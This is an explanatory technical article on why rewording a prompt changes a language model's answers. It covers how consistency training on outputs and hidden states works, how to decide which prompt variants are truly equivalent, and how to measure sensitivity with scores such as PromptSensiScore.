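# Training language models for consistent internal states across prompt variants

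## Why rewording a prompt can change a model's answer

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text. A program picks one fragment, appends it to the prompt and runs the network again, until the answer is complete. A user can ask the same question with a synonym in place of one word, with numbers instead of letters before the options, with a typing error, or with a remark about which answer seems right. Users usually expect the same answer to every version, but models often give different ones. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity.

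Consistency training is a family of methods for reducing that sensitivity. A developer collects prompt variants, which are versions of a prompt that should get the same answer, and trains the model to make its outputs differ less across them. Some methods reduce differences in the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. Usually one version, the reference prompt, serves as the standard for the others. Much of the research uses wrapped prompts, which contain the whole reference prompt plus added text, such as a user's opinion. Added text that points to an answer without giving valid evidence for it is called a cue. The aim is invariance, which means that the output or the internal computation stays the same when the prompt changes in a specified way.

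### One question on its way through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which turn text into a row of vectors (lists of numbers) and pass them through a stack of layers. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, traced how two small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (28 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers), process multiple-choice questions. One of their prompts states that an object is white and asks for its color. It then lists white, grey, black and brown as options A to D and ends with "Answer: (", so the natural continuation is a letter.

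A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The splits depend on spelling and spacing, not meaning. *Mind the Gap* (2025) points out, for example, that in Llama 3.1 the letter D has the number 35 on its own and 423 with a space in front. The model then looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector learned in training.

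From here on every token position carries one running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. A layer has two parts. Attention computes a weighted mixture of information from the current position and the positions before it. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

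$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The value of the stream at one token and one layer is a hidden state, or activation. Because attention draws only on the current and earlier positions, the last token is the only one whose hidden state can reflect the whole prompt, and the prediction comes from there. The model normalises the last vector (LN), multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

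$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\, \text{LN}(h_L))$$

If A gets the highest probability, the model's answer is "white".

To find out when the answer forms, Wong and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict some fact from a hidden state. Right after the last option, probes in the middle layers could already predict which option the model would choose. Near "Answer: (", probes could predict which letter the model was about to produce, but only in later layers. When the researchers shuffled the letters and kept the options in order, the early signal still tracked the chosen option, not its new letter. They conclude that the model first selects an option and then binds it to a letter. They trained these probes on school science questions, and the pattern also held on the color task.

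### Where two wordings part

Suppose two prompts differ only in their question: one asks "What color is this object?" and the other asks "Which color does the object have?" The computations are identical up to the first changed word, because no position receives information from later text. At the changed word, the token IDs differ, and so do the embeddings. The tokens after the question (the four options and "Answer: (") are the same in both prompts, but attention at each of them mixes in vectors from the changed words, so their hidden states differ too. If the rewording adds or removes a token, it also shifts the position of every later token. Nothing in the architecture makes the hidden states converge again, so any agreement at the end comes from training.

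Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, measured this drift. They put the same questions into twelve templates, and in Llama3.2-3B the distance between the hidden states of two versions grew from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. To connect that distance with the output, they approximate the model as locally linear. The log probability of the correct answer $y$ can then change by at most the length of its gradient (how steeply it responds to the hidden state) times the distance:

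$$|\Delta \log p(y)| \le \lVert \nabla_h \log p(y) \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta h \rVert$$

The gradient shrinks in later layers, but the product still grows. This evidence is limited because the product is only an upper bound on the difference, which may itself be small. The linear approximation is also doubtful for hidden states that are far apart, and whether a distance of 70 is far depends on the lengths of the vectors. Liu and Chu provide stronger evidence from an intervention, in which sensitivity fell when they forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer. All their models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters.

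A drift in the hidden states changes the answer only if another letter overtakes the leading one. A rewording might change which option the model selects when two are nearly tied, or it might leave the selection intact but disturb the binding of that option to its letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) found a sign of difficulty with binding. Given unusual letters such as Q, Z, R and X, some models first favoured the familiar A to D and switched to the letters in the prompt only in a late layer. *Mind the Gap* compared treating the space before the answer letter as part of the prompt with treating it as part of the answer token. This small change alone shifted the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 72B on one benchmark by more than 11%.

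### How sensitive recent models are

Larger models still show the effect, though its size depends heavily on the kind of change. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how much accuracy models lost under the worst version of each kind of change. Typing errors, split words and similar damage lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Paraphrases lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by only 0.4 points, but GPT-5's by 5.7. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which probably understates what it can do, and a language model wrote the paraphrases, which may have made the questions easier to process. On logical-reasoning problems, *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reshuffling the premises hardly affected GPT-4.1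 and GPT-5, while fully rewriting them lowered scores by a further 9 and 11 points.

Other studies find that rewording has little effect on accuracy. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% on about a thousand questions from the American law-school admission test, whether the prompt was plain, assigned the model an expert persona or demanded a strict format. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from crude scoring. When they graded the model Gemma-2 by the probabilities of the option labels, its accuracy across twelve templates had a standard deviation of 0.28. When a second language model graded the written answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. This is a serious objection to the older, larger figures, but average accuracy can stay steady even when some answers change from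 right to wrong and others from wrong to right. In the sample that Hua and colleagues had people check, 73% of the questions were answered correctly under all twelve templates or incorrectly under all twelve, and on the rest, correctness varied with the template.

Some changes in a model's answers would happen without any rewording, since a model can answer the identical prompt differently on a second try. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, separated the two effects for four models on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations, correctness varied more often between different wordings than between repeated tries of one wording. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% across wordings and 6.6% across repeats. The evidence is less clear for the order of answer options. *One Bias Score,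 Two Factors* (2026) tested three closed models, and reordering changed the answers of two of them about as often as repeating the same prompt did.

Sensitivity to wording is a real problem, at least for paraphrases and typing errors, but a smaller one than a comparison of raw benchmark scores would suggest. It also seems to be concentrated in questions at the edge of a model's ability. Faghih and colleagues found that for a typical model, the outcome depended on the wording for 55% of the questions in TruthfulQA but only 6% in SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that the models mostly got wrong however they were worded.

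### What should stay the same

A developer who wants a model to respond consistently to two prompts has to choose what should match. The loosest standard requires only that the most probable answer be the same. For example, a model might assign options A to D probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 on a reference prompt, and 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 on a variant (invented numbers). The model meets this standard because A is the most probable answer on both prompts, even though the probabilities differ.

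Requiring two prompts to produce the same output distribution is stricter than requiring the same top answer. In this example, the top answer stays the same, but B's probability triples. A developer may care about that because a rewording with a slightly stronger effect could make B the top answer, or because the model samples its answers from these probabilities.

Matching the hidden states is stricter still. If the last token has the same final-layer hidden state under both prompts, the distribution must also be the same, because the model computes it from that state with a fixed function. Again, the converse is false. The normalisation before $W_U$ discards the vector's length, so two final states that differ only in length give practically the same probabilities, and states in earlier layers can differ in many more ways without affecting the output. Matching a middle layer at only a few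 tokens does not guarantee the same answer, since later layers still use information from all the other positions.

The strictest consistency target is not necessarily the best one, because a model needs some record of the wording, for instance to quote the question back. If a variant swaps the correct option's letter with another option's, the model should still choose the same option but output its new letter.

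### One objective, two losses

Training needs a loss, a number that falls as the model's behaviour gets closer to what the developer wants. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the loss for consistency training in a general form, which Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, adopt:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\left[\, d\big(f_\theta(x,\tau_1),\, f_\theta(x,\tau_2)\big) \right]$$

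The prompt is $x$, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are two ways of altering or presenting it, one of which may leave it unchanged. The function $f_\theta$ extracts the quantity that should match across the two versions from a model with parameters $\theta$, and $d$ measures the disagreement. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and alterations. Gautam and colleagues call these choices the perturbation source ($\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$), the agreement target ($f_\theta$) and the disagreement metric ($d$). The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so two identical wrong answers have a loss of zero.

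Developers usually minimise such a loss by fine-tuning, or continuing to train a finished model on a modest set of new examples. To save memory, they often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA): they freeze the original weights and train only a small add-on, the adapter, whose output is added to that of the frozen weights. Gautam and colleagues switch the adapter off to compute the reference side and on to compute the variant side, so they need only one copy of the model.

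For an output loss, the perturbation might be a user's opinion added to a question, and the quantity that should agree is the distribution over next tokens. The usual measure is cross-entropy, which is high when the variant gives low probability to tokens that the reference prompt makes likely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} = -\sum_t \sum_v p_{\text{ref}}^{(t)}(v)\, \log p_{\text{var}}^{(t)}(v)$$

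The sums run over the token positions $t$ under comparison and the vocabulary tokens $v$. In the invented example above, with one position and natural logarithms, the cross-entropy is 1.07. It would be 0.94 if the variant matched perfectly, because the reference distribution is uncertain. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence subtracts that 0.94, which leaves 0.13 here, and is zero exactly when the distributions are equal. As long as the reference distribution stays fixed, training on either measure changes the model in the same direction. Africa and Mani use this cross-entropy in their version of bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which trains a model to answer a wrapped prompt the way it answered the reference prompt.

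A stop-gradient keeps the reference side fixed. Without it, training could close the gap by moving the reference answer toward the one the user's opinion suggested.

A hidden-state loss can keep the same pairs of prompts and change the other two ingredients. The quantity that should agree is now the residual stream at every layer, and a simple measure of disagreement is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding entries of two vectors:

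$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hidden}} = \frac{\alpha}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \text{MSE}\big(h_\ell^{\text{ref}},\, h_\ell^{\text{var}}\big)$$

$L$ is the number of layers. Africa and Mani use this loss for activation consistency training (ACT). They set the scaling factor $\alpha$ to 0.0001 because activations can reach magnitudes in the hundreds, and squaring them could otherwise cause numerical overflow. An alternative measure is cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors and so depends only on their directions. Gautam and colleagues apply it to states inside the feed-forward networks.

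Unlike a loss on the answer alone, the hidden-state loss requires each hidden state to have a counterpart in the other prompt. A wrapped prompt contains the text of the reference prompt, so the shared tokens can be paired, but the words that a paraphrase replaces have no obvious counterpart. In the color question, only the text that both versions share, such as the options and "Answer: (", lines up token by token. This is probably one reason research on hidden states has relied much more on added text than on ordinary rewording.

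## Deciding which prompt variants count as equivalent

A consistency loss penalises any difference between the model's internal states on two paired prompts, whether or not the prompts should have the same answer. If one prompt asks for a speed in kilometres per hour and the other asks for the same speed in metres per second, training pushes the model toward the same number for both. The loss can't reveal that the pairing is wrong, so the developer has to catch the mistake when choosing the pairs.

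### Comparing acceptable answers

A good test is whether the same answers would be acceptable. Let $A(x)$ be the set of acceptable answers to a prompt $x$. A variant $x'$ is equivalent to $x$ if

$$A(x') = T(A(x))$$

where $T$ is a known conversion. For an ordinary paraphrase, $T$ changes nothing. If the variant reorders the options of a multiple-choice question, $T$ replaces each old letter with the new one, and if the variant is a translation, $T$ translates the answers. Faghih and colleagues asked their annotators nearly the same thing, namely whether two formulations were interchangeable "without changing the desired answer or behavior".

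Whether two prompts count as equivalent depends on what the developer wants from the model. Adding "Show your working" to an arithmetic question doesn't change the correct final number, but it changes which full responses are acceptable. Nobody can list all the acceptable answers to a request such as "Write a short story", so the developer must instead check whether both prompts impose the same requirements.

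Two different questions can have the same answer by coincidence, such as "What is 2 + 2?" and "What is 2 × 2?" Training on this pair as equivalent might teach the model to treat the two signs alike. The answers to equivalent prompts should therefore still match when the numbers or names in both prompts change together.

Similar wording is a poor substitute for this test. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, points out that "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" mean the same thing without sharing a word, while deleting "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses its meaning. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, measure differences in wording by lexical deviation, the share of distinct words that appear in only one of the two texts.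 By this measure, the paraphrase scores 1, the maximum, and the reversed sentence scores 1 − 6/7, or 0.14.

Sentence embeddings, which represent a whole sentence as one vector, handle the procrastination pair better because sentences on related subjects tend to get similar vectors. For the same reason, two prompts can score as very similar even when one negates the other or contains a different number, so a high score isn't evidence that they have the same answer.

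### Eight kinds of change

Replacing a word with a synonym preserves the task only if both words mean the same thing in that sentence. In one of Wahle's examples, "bank" can become "financial institute" when someone deposits money there, but not when a boat is tied up on it. Language models often make poor substitutions. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), researchers asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek for specific kinds of paraphrase, and only 62% of DeepSeek's synonym substitutions were valid. Nearly half of the errors were unrealistic wordings rather than changes in meaning.

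Changing a prompt's syntax keeps it equivalent as long as the roles stay the same. "Which team beat Spain?" and "Which team did Spain beat?" use almost the same words but swap the roles, so they have different answers. In *SPENCE* (2026), researchers restructured questions about databases and had people compare 300 rewrites with the originals. The reviewers accepted more than 85%, and accepted heavily restructured questions about as often as lightly restructured ones. *Say It Another Way* found that only 33% of ChatGPT's attempts to switch between active and passive voice were valid, and 39% of DeepSeek's. But most of the errors were failures to follow the instruction, so these figures don't show that a change of voice usually alters the meaning.

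A typing error preserves the task if a reader can tell which word the user meant. The dangerous errors produce another valid word or number. For example, "The drug is now approved" and "The drug is not approved" differ by one letter. Even an obvious typing error can change the task if the question is about spelling.

Layout matters only when it carries information. An extra blank line before a question about history is harmless, but indentation in Python determines which instructions a loop repeats. In a plain-text table, alignment may be all that connects a number to its heading.

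Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question produces an equivalent prompt unless one option refers to others, as "both A and B" does. The developer then has to rewrite that option too.

A factual question usually has the same correct answer after translation. But Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* that the correct answer can differ between languages and cultures. For instance, the right emergency number depends on the country, and the language of a prompt is some evidence of where the user is. They also found that Gemma3-12B-it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.90 after "The capital of France is" and only 0.13 after the German version. The two prompts are still equivalent, because equivalence depends on which answers are acceptable, not on how probable the model makes them.

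Changing a prompt's tone does not affect the answer to an arithmetic question, but it may affect which response is acceptable in a conversation. A frightened user may need a shorter and gentler reply than a curious one. Some edits that look like politeness also change the requirements. For example, replacing "You must cite sources" with "You may cite sources" makes citation optional.

Adding an opinion such as "I think the answer is B" to a factual question doesn't change the correct answer, even when the opinion is right. "I measured it and got B" is different because it reports evidence. In "I think it's B, do you agree?", the opinion is part of the question. A developer who treats every added sentence as an irrelevant cue would train the model to ignore evidence.

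### Which changes affect performance

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues tested how much the kind of rewording matters. They took the instructions for 120 tasks, such as writing headlines and classifying emotions, and had a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 rewrite each instruction in 26 ways. These fall into six families, including changes to vocabulary, syntax and word forms. They ran five open models on the rewritten instructions, the largest being Command R+ with 104 billion parameters.

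The largest median gains were only 1.26%, from changes to vocabulary, and 1.19%, from changes to syntax. No type of change helped consistently. Changes to word forms raised Command R+'s score on summarisation by 23.6% but lowered Llama 3 8B's by 16.4%. The amount of rewording did not predict the effect either. For Llama 3 70B, the average correlation between lexical deviation and performance was 0.02. All five models are more than two years old, so the exact effect sizes probably don't carry over to current models.

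Some of these rewrites are not equivalent by the test above. One changes "generate a headline" to "generate a concise headline", which raised the score from 0.60 to 0.78 on a measure of overlap with a reference answer. Another replaces "Determine how people feel about this text" with a request to choose between positive, negative and neutral. Both rewrites specify the task more precisely, so part of the reported sensitivity is probably a correct response to a better instruction.

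The direction of training also matters for the headline pair. Any concise headline satisfies both prompts, but a long one satisfies only the looser one. If the concise prompt is the fixed reference, the model learns to give answers that are acceptable for both, though it loses some variety on the looser prompt. If the looser prompt is the reference, the model could learn to write long headlines for users who asked for short ones.

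### Checking candidate variants

Many developers use a language model to write the variants, and its instructions can prevent some errors. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), for example, instructed the model to preserve the meaning and avoid negations. But a fluent rewrite may not be equivalent to the original. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark that generates scientific questions from templates, had three models rephrase the questions and checked 50 rewrites from each by hand. Of Gemma 3 27B's rewrites, 96% were fluent but only 62% were equivalent. The figures were 94% and 78% for Qwen3 4B, and 100% and 96% for GPT-OSS 20B.

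One automatic check is two-way entailment. A natural language inference (NLI) model estimates whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The check has to run in both directions because a specific sentence entails a more general one, but not the reverse. If a chihuahua is sick, then a dog is sick, but a sick dog could be a poodle. Since questions are neither true nor false, the developer first has to turn them into statements, for instance by filling in the same answer to both questions.

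Some filters only look for contradictions. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026), a study of stereotypes in four languages, kept a paraphrase if its embedding similarity to the original was at least 0.7 and its contradiction score was below 0.8 in both directions. This would let through many changes in specificity, since "My dog is sick" doesn't contradict "My chihuahua is sick". Native speakers therefore also reviewed a sample, but each checked 200 pairs in at most an hour, an average of no more than 18 seconds per pair.

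A direct way to test whether two prompt variants are equivalent is to have each solved separately and compare the answers. The solver should not be the model in training, because its sensitivity to wording would make it answer some equivalent variants differently, and good variants would be rejected. A person, a stronger model or a calculation is safer. Repeating the test with different numbers in both variants exposes pairs whose answers matched by coincidence.

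Human reviewers need to know which differences count. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), native speakers judged separately whether two sentences made the same claim and whether the paraphrase sounded natural. They were told to ignore style and word order, but to reject any paraphrase that flipped a negation, changed a number, name or modal verb, reversed a comparison, swapped subject and object, or changed the tense in a way that affected the meaning. They corrected bad paraphrases instead of discarding them. Discarding them would have biased the set toward sentences that are easy to rephrase.

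Combining these checks can work well. Faghih and colleagues tested their automatic filter on 1,072 pairs, and it matched human judgments on 96.9% to 98.0% of them, depending on the benchmark. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses an NLI filter and language-model judges, and this pipeline matched human judgments on more than 92% of about 1,250 pairs. The two results may not be independent, because both papers report the same number of pairs for each of the three benchmarks they share. In a stricter version of the pipeline, the researchers kept a paraphrase only when every judge accepted it, and models still answered inconsistently. This is good evidence that faulty paraphrases do not explain most of the sensitivity.

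Even if each variant has only a 3% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a set of ten has a 26% chance of containing at least one wrong variant.

### How RoParQ selects its questions

*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) is a dataset of paraphrased multiple-choice questions for measuring and training consistency. It draws on three benchmarks of general knowledge and common sense (MMLU, ARC and CommonsenseQA) and one of mathematics (MathQA). Choi first removed questions that came with a passage to read, contained a blank to fill in, did not end with a question mark, or were longer than three sentences. Choi also removed questions of fewer than ten words, reasoning that they are hard to rephrase without changing their meaning. This left 31,610 of about 142,000 questions. The filter is sensible, but it excludes the short questions that many users ask.

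Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then each wrote one paraphrase per question. Their prompts included the options, the correct answer, and instructions to change only the question's wording and keep its meaning exactly the same. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered the original and both paraphrases, each with the options in eight different orders, for 24 responses per question. Choi called a version "perfectly correct" if the model got it right in all eight orders, and kept a question only if one or two of its three versions were perfectly correct. The final dataset has 10,274 questions, 7,140 of them mathematical.

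The evidence that the paraphrases preserve meaning is weak. Choi reports no human review or entailment check and relies on accuracy being similar across the three versions. On general knowledge, Llama scored 78.5% on the originals and 77.0% and 79.2% on the paraphrases. On mathematics, it scored 59.7% on the originals but 53.8% on Gemini's paraphrases. Either harder wording or altered questions could explain that gap, and accuracy alone is not enough to tell which.

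The selection step makes this worse, because a paraphrase that changes the question is likely to make the model miss the original answer, which is the pattern the filter selects for. In a made-up example, 50 of 1,000 questions have a faulty paraphrase. If the filter keeps all 50 and about a third of the other 950, the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to nearly 14%. A human check of a few hundred questions from the final set would show how large the problem is. Because the pass mark is strict, a single miss in one of the eight option orders can also make a question count as inconsistent, so some of the questions probably reflect sensitivity to option order more than to paraphrase.

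### When small rewrites add up

If the acceptable answers match exactly at every step, they also match at the two ends of a chain of rewrites. Reviewers and similarity scores accept near matches, however, and small differences can accumulate:

1. What time does the nightclub close?
2. When does the club close?
3. When is the club closing?
4. When is the club closing down?

Each question is a plausible rewording of the one before it, but the answer to the first is a time of night and the answer to the last is the date the business closes permanently. This change in meaning is possible because the third question can be read either way.

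A developer can avoid this by writing every variant from the reference prompt and checking it against that prompt, never against another variant. Paraphrasing a paraphrase also compounds ordinary errors. If 96% of rewrites are sound and errors never cancel, about 82% are still sound after five rounds. At Gemma's rate of 62%, only about 38% are still sound after two.

### Choosing the reference prompt

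The obvious reference for a wrapped prompt is the text without the wrapping, but with two paraphrases or translations, neither is the obvious choice. Liu and colleagues tested what happens when the developer chooses the wrong reference. They trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions consistently in English and Swahili, and varied how strongly its answers in each language were anchored to its original ones. The model was much less accurate in Swahili. Consistency, a score of how similarly the model ranks the options in the two languages, started at 49.4.

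| Anchor | Change in English accuracy (points) | Change in Swahili accuracy (points) | Consistency after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally | −4.80 | +2.29 | 59.2 |
| Swahili | −11.74 | +0.18 | 59.5 |
| English | slightly up | +4.24 | 56.6 |

Anchoring on Swahili gave the highest consistency and did the most damage, so a developer can't use consistency to choose the anchor. Liu and colleagues recommend anchoring on the language with better or more important answers, and weighting the two languages equally when their answers are similarly good. They also suggest testing the choice on a small validation set and counting how many answers change in each language. If many answers change in the language that should stay fixed, the anchor is too weak.

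They did not test the choice of reference prompt on paraphrases. A model's accuracy usually differs far less between two paraphrases than between English and Swahili, so a poor choice would probably do less harm. If the model is clearly more accurate with one wording on questions with known answers, that wording should be the reference. Otherwise, training can move the internal states for both wordings toward each other.

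Another possibility is to use, for each question, the version on which the model is more confident. Liu and colleagues found some support for this in Qwen2.5-14B, which was much more confident on questions it got right. Its average entropy, which is higher when probability is spread over more options, was 0.41 for right answers and 0.98 for wrong ones. Choosing by confidence would be risky when a version includes an added opinion, because the opinion itself may make the model confident.

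### One question and eight variants

An example of a reference prompt is "A train covers 150 kilometres in 2 hours. What is its average speed in kilometres per hour? Reply with the number only." The only acceptable answer is 75.

| Variant | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Covers" becomes "travels" and "average" becomes "mean" | Equivalent | Both pairs of words mean the same thing here. |
| "Reply with the number only. In kilometres per hour, what is the average speed of a train that takes 2 hours to cover 150 kilometres?" | Equivalent | The order changes, but every quantity keeps its role. |
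| "Train" becomes "trian" and "hours" becomes "huors" | Equivalent | A reader can recover both words. An error in "150" would be different. |
| The user adds "I think it's 80." | Equivalent | The opinion is no evidence against the distance and time in the prompt. |
| "A train does not cover 150 kilometres in 2 hours", with the rest unchanged | Different | The prompt no longer gives enough information to calculate a speed. |
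| "Kilometres per hour" becomes "metres per second" | Different | The speed is the same, but the correct number is now about 20.8. |
| "Reply with the number only" becomes "Reply in a full sentence" | Different | The number is still 75, but "75" alone is no longer an acceptable reply. |
| "How fast is it?" replaces the middle sentence | Ambiguous | The prompt does not name a unit, so 75, 20.8 and 46.6 (miles per hour) are all defensible. |

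The variants that change the unit or the format can still be useful if the developer specifies a conversion. Dividing the reference answer by 3.6 gives the target in metres per second, and comparing only the number in the reply lets the developer treat a full sentence as equivalent. The negated version has no such conversion, so it belongs in a separate test of whether the model still distinguishes it from the original. The simplest way to fix the ambiguous version is to put the unit back. Many readers would infer kilometres per hour from the first sentence, and a developer who agrees could keep the variant with 75 as its target, but the model would learn to assume a unit that the user did not state.

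## Measuring sensitivity in answers and in hidden states

To find out whether training has made a model more consistent, a developer should measure its sensitivity before and after, with the same prompt variants and the same scoring. Accuracy alone can miss the problem completely. Suppose a model answers four questions in four wordings each, and each wording makes it miss a different question:

| Measure | Result |
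|---|---|
| Accuracy under each wording | 75% |
| Standard deviation of accuracy across wordings | 0 |
| Accuracy under the worst single wording | 75% |
| Questions answered correctly in every wording | 0% |
| Pairs of wordings with one right and one wrong answer | 50% |

*POSIX* (2024) points out that most benchmarks and many model announcements report only performance. Readers therefore can't tell a prompt-sensitive model from a stable one.

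"Worst-variant accuracy" can mean accuracy under the single worst wording (75% here) or accuracy when each question is scored on its own worst wording (0%). The second, stricter measure is closer to what matters to users, who don't know which wording will fail. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) describes one benchmark of this kind, RobustAlpacaEval, which has ten paraphrases of every query. Strict accuracy falls as the number of variants grows. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each variant correctly gets all 12 variants right only 28% of the time. Evaluations before and after training therefore have to use the same number of variants.

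Pairwise agreement is the share of variant pairs that get the same answer, right or wrong. It doesn't need an answer key, so a developer can use it on questions whose answers nobody has checked.

### PromptSensiScore

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, introduced a widely used score for single questions, PromptSensiScore (PSS). Let $Y_i$ be 1 if the model answers variant $i$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. For a question with $n$ variants, the score is the average difference over all pairs:

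$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j} |Y_i - Y_j|}{n(n-1)/2}$$

PSS is the mean of $S$ over all questions. With 12 templates there are 66 pairs. If the model is right under 9 templates and wrong under 3, then 9 × 3 = 27 pairs differ, and $S$ is 27/66, or 0.41. Zhuo and colleagues generally consider a model robust if its PSS is below 0.1. For open-ended tasks, they replace $Y_i$ with a quality score between 0 and 1 assigned by another language model.

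A model that is always wrong gets a perfect PSS of 0 because no pair of its answers differs in correctness, even if it answers B, C and D in turn when the correct answer is A. PSS is therefore only informative alongside accuracy and pairwise agreement.

Accuracy also limits how high PSS can go. If a share $p$ of the variants get a correct answer, then

$$S = 2p(1-p)\,\frac{n}{n-1}$$

With 12 templates, a question's PSS peaks at 0.55, when six answers are right and six are wrong. A model with an average accuracy of 96% can't have a PSS above 0.084, so it stays below the 0.1 threshold even if its errors depend on the wording as much as possible. On three of their four benchmarks, Zhuo and colleagues found that more accurate models had lower PSS, which is at least partly because high accuracy limits how large PSS can be.

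Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters, corrects for this. With the templates as raters and $a$ as average accuracy, it works out to

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{PSS}}{2a(1-a)}$$

Kappa is 1 when the model answers each question either always correctly or always incorrectly, and around 0 when right and wrong answers are scattered at random. It is undefined for a model that is always wrong, which is less misleading than giving that model a perfect score.

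Random sampling also makes some pairs differ. To correct for this, researchers can calculate the same scores on repeated runs of one prompt, as Faghih and colleagues did, and count only the excess over that baseline as sensitivity to wording.

### When a rewrite breaks the output format

A response can contain the right answer and still be useless to a program that expects a single letter. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, tested for this problem using 150 queries, five variants of each and five compact models, with the temperature set to zero to remove deliberate randomness from sampling. When the original prompt asked for a bare label or choice, rewriting its content often made the models reply in conversational prose. Only about 22% of the responses to these variants contained the correct label, and Liu and Meng describe the other 78% as having left the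 set of allowed answers. The two figures add up to 100% without counting wrong labels given in the right format, so the 78% may include some of those. The type of task predicted the failures better than the choice of model did.

Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, measured answers and format separately. Eight open models sorted 4,000 news excerpts into four categories and had to reply in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read. The researchers wrote a base prompt and three paraphrases, and ran each three times. These are the results for two of the models:

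| Model and prompt | Responses with readable JSON | Same category as under the base prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 98.6% | |
| Qwen2.5-7B, paraphrase 1 | 31.2% | 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, paraphrase 2 | 97.9% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, paraphrase 3 | 30.9% | 95.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 94.7% | |
| Llama-3-8B, paraphrase 1 | 14.8% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, paraphrase 2 | 27.8% | 91.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, paraphrase 3 | 96.0% | 93.9% |

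When Qwen received the base prompt three times, it produced readable JSON every time for 98.4% of the excerpts, so chance doesn't explain the drops. Five of the other models mostly kept to the format under every paraphrase.

But the paraphrases are not fully equivalent. The base prompt and paraphrase 2 require one field to be "a list", while paraphrases 1 and 3 only say that it must contain three substrings. Qwen failed on exactly the two prompts without the word "list", and in the example that Maiti and Chowdhury print, the error is a missing list. Qwen still broke an instruction to output JSON, but the rewording had removed a useful part of the specification. The missing word can't explain Llama's results, because Llama failed on paraphrase 2 and coped with paraphrase 3.

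### How much sensitivity comes from the scoring

If a scoring program looks for a letter and the model writes a sentence, the program may mark a correct answer wrong. Errors like this are part of the case that Hua and colleagues make against crude scoring. The Gemma-2 results mentioned earlier come from ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions. Accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates with probability scoring, but was about 0.90 under all of them with a language model as judge. (They also report a range of 0.17 for the judged scores, which must be an error. Twelve values that span 0.17 have a standard deviation of at least 0.03, and theirs was 0.005.)

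The ranking of models also became steadier. For four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means that every template ranks the models identically. Rule-based scoring can also give steady rankings. On mathematics problems, where the scoring program recognised equivalent expressions, the correlation was 0.96, the same as with the judge.

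Research also suggests that scoring answer options by probability partly measures their phrasing. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), paraphrasing only the correct options raised a 1-billion-parameter model's English score from 33.3% to at least 62%.

The argument is weaker on hard questions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the rank correlation for the same four open models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Human graders checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA questions and found that correctness depended on the template for 48% of them, compared with 14% on ARC-Challenge. Kappa was 0.67 on GPQA and 0.77 on ARC-Challenge. With these human grades, the formula above gives Gemma-2 a PSS of around 0.04 (robust) on ARC-Challenge, assuming 90% accuracy, and between 0.08 and 0.16 (borderline) on GPQA.

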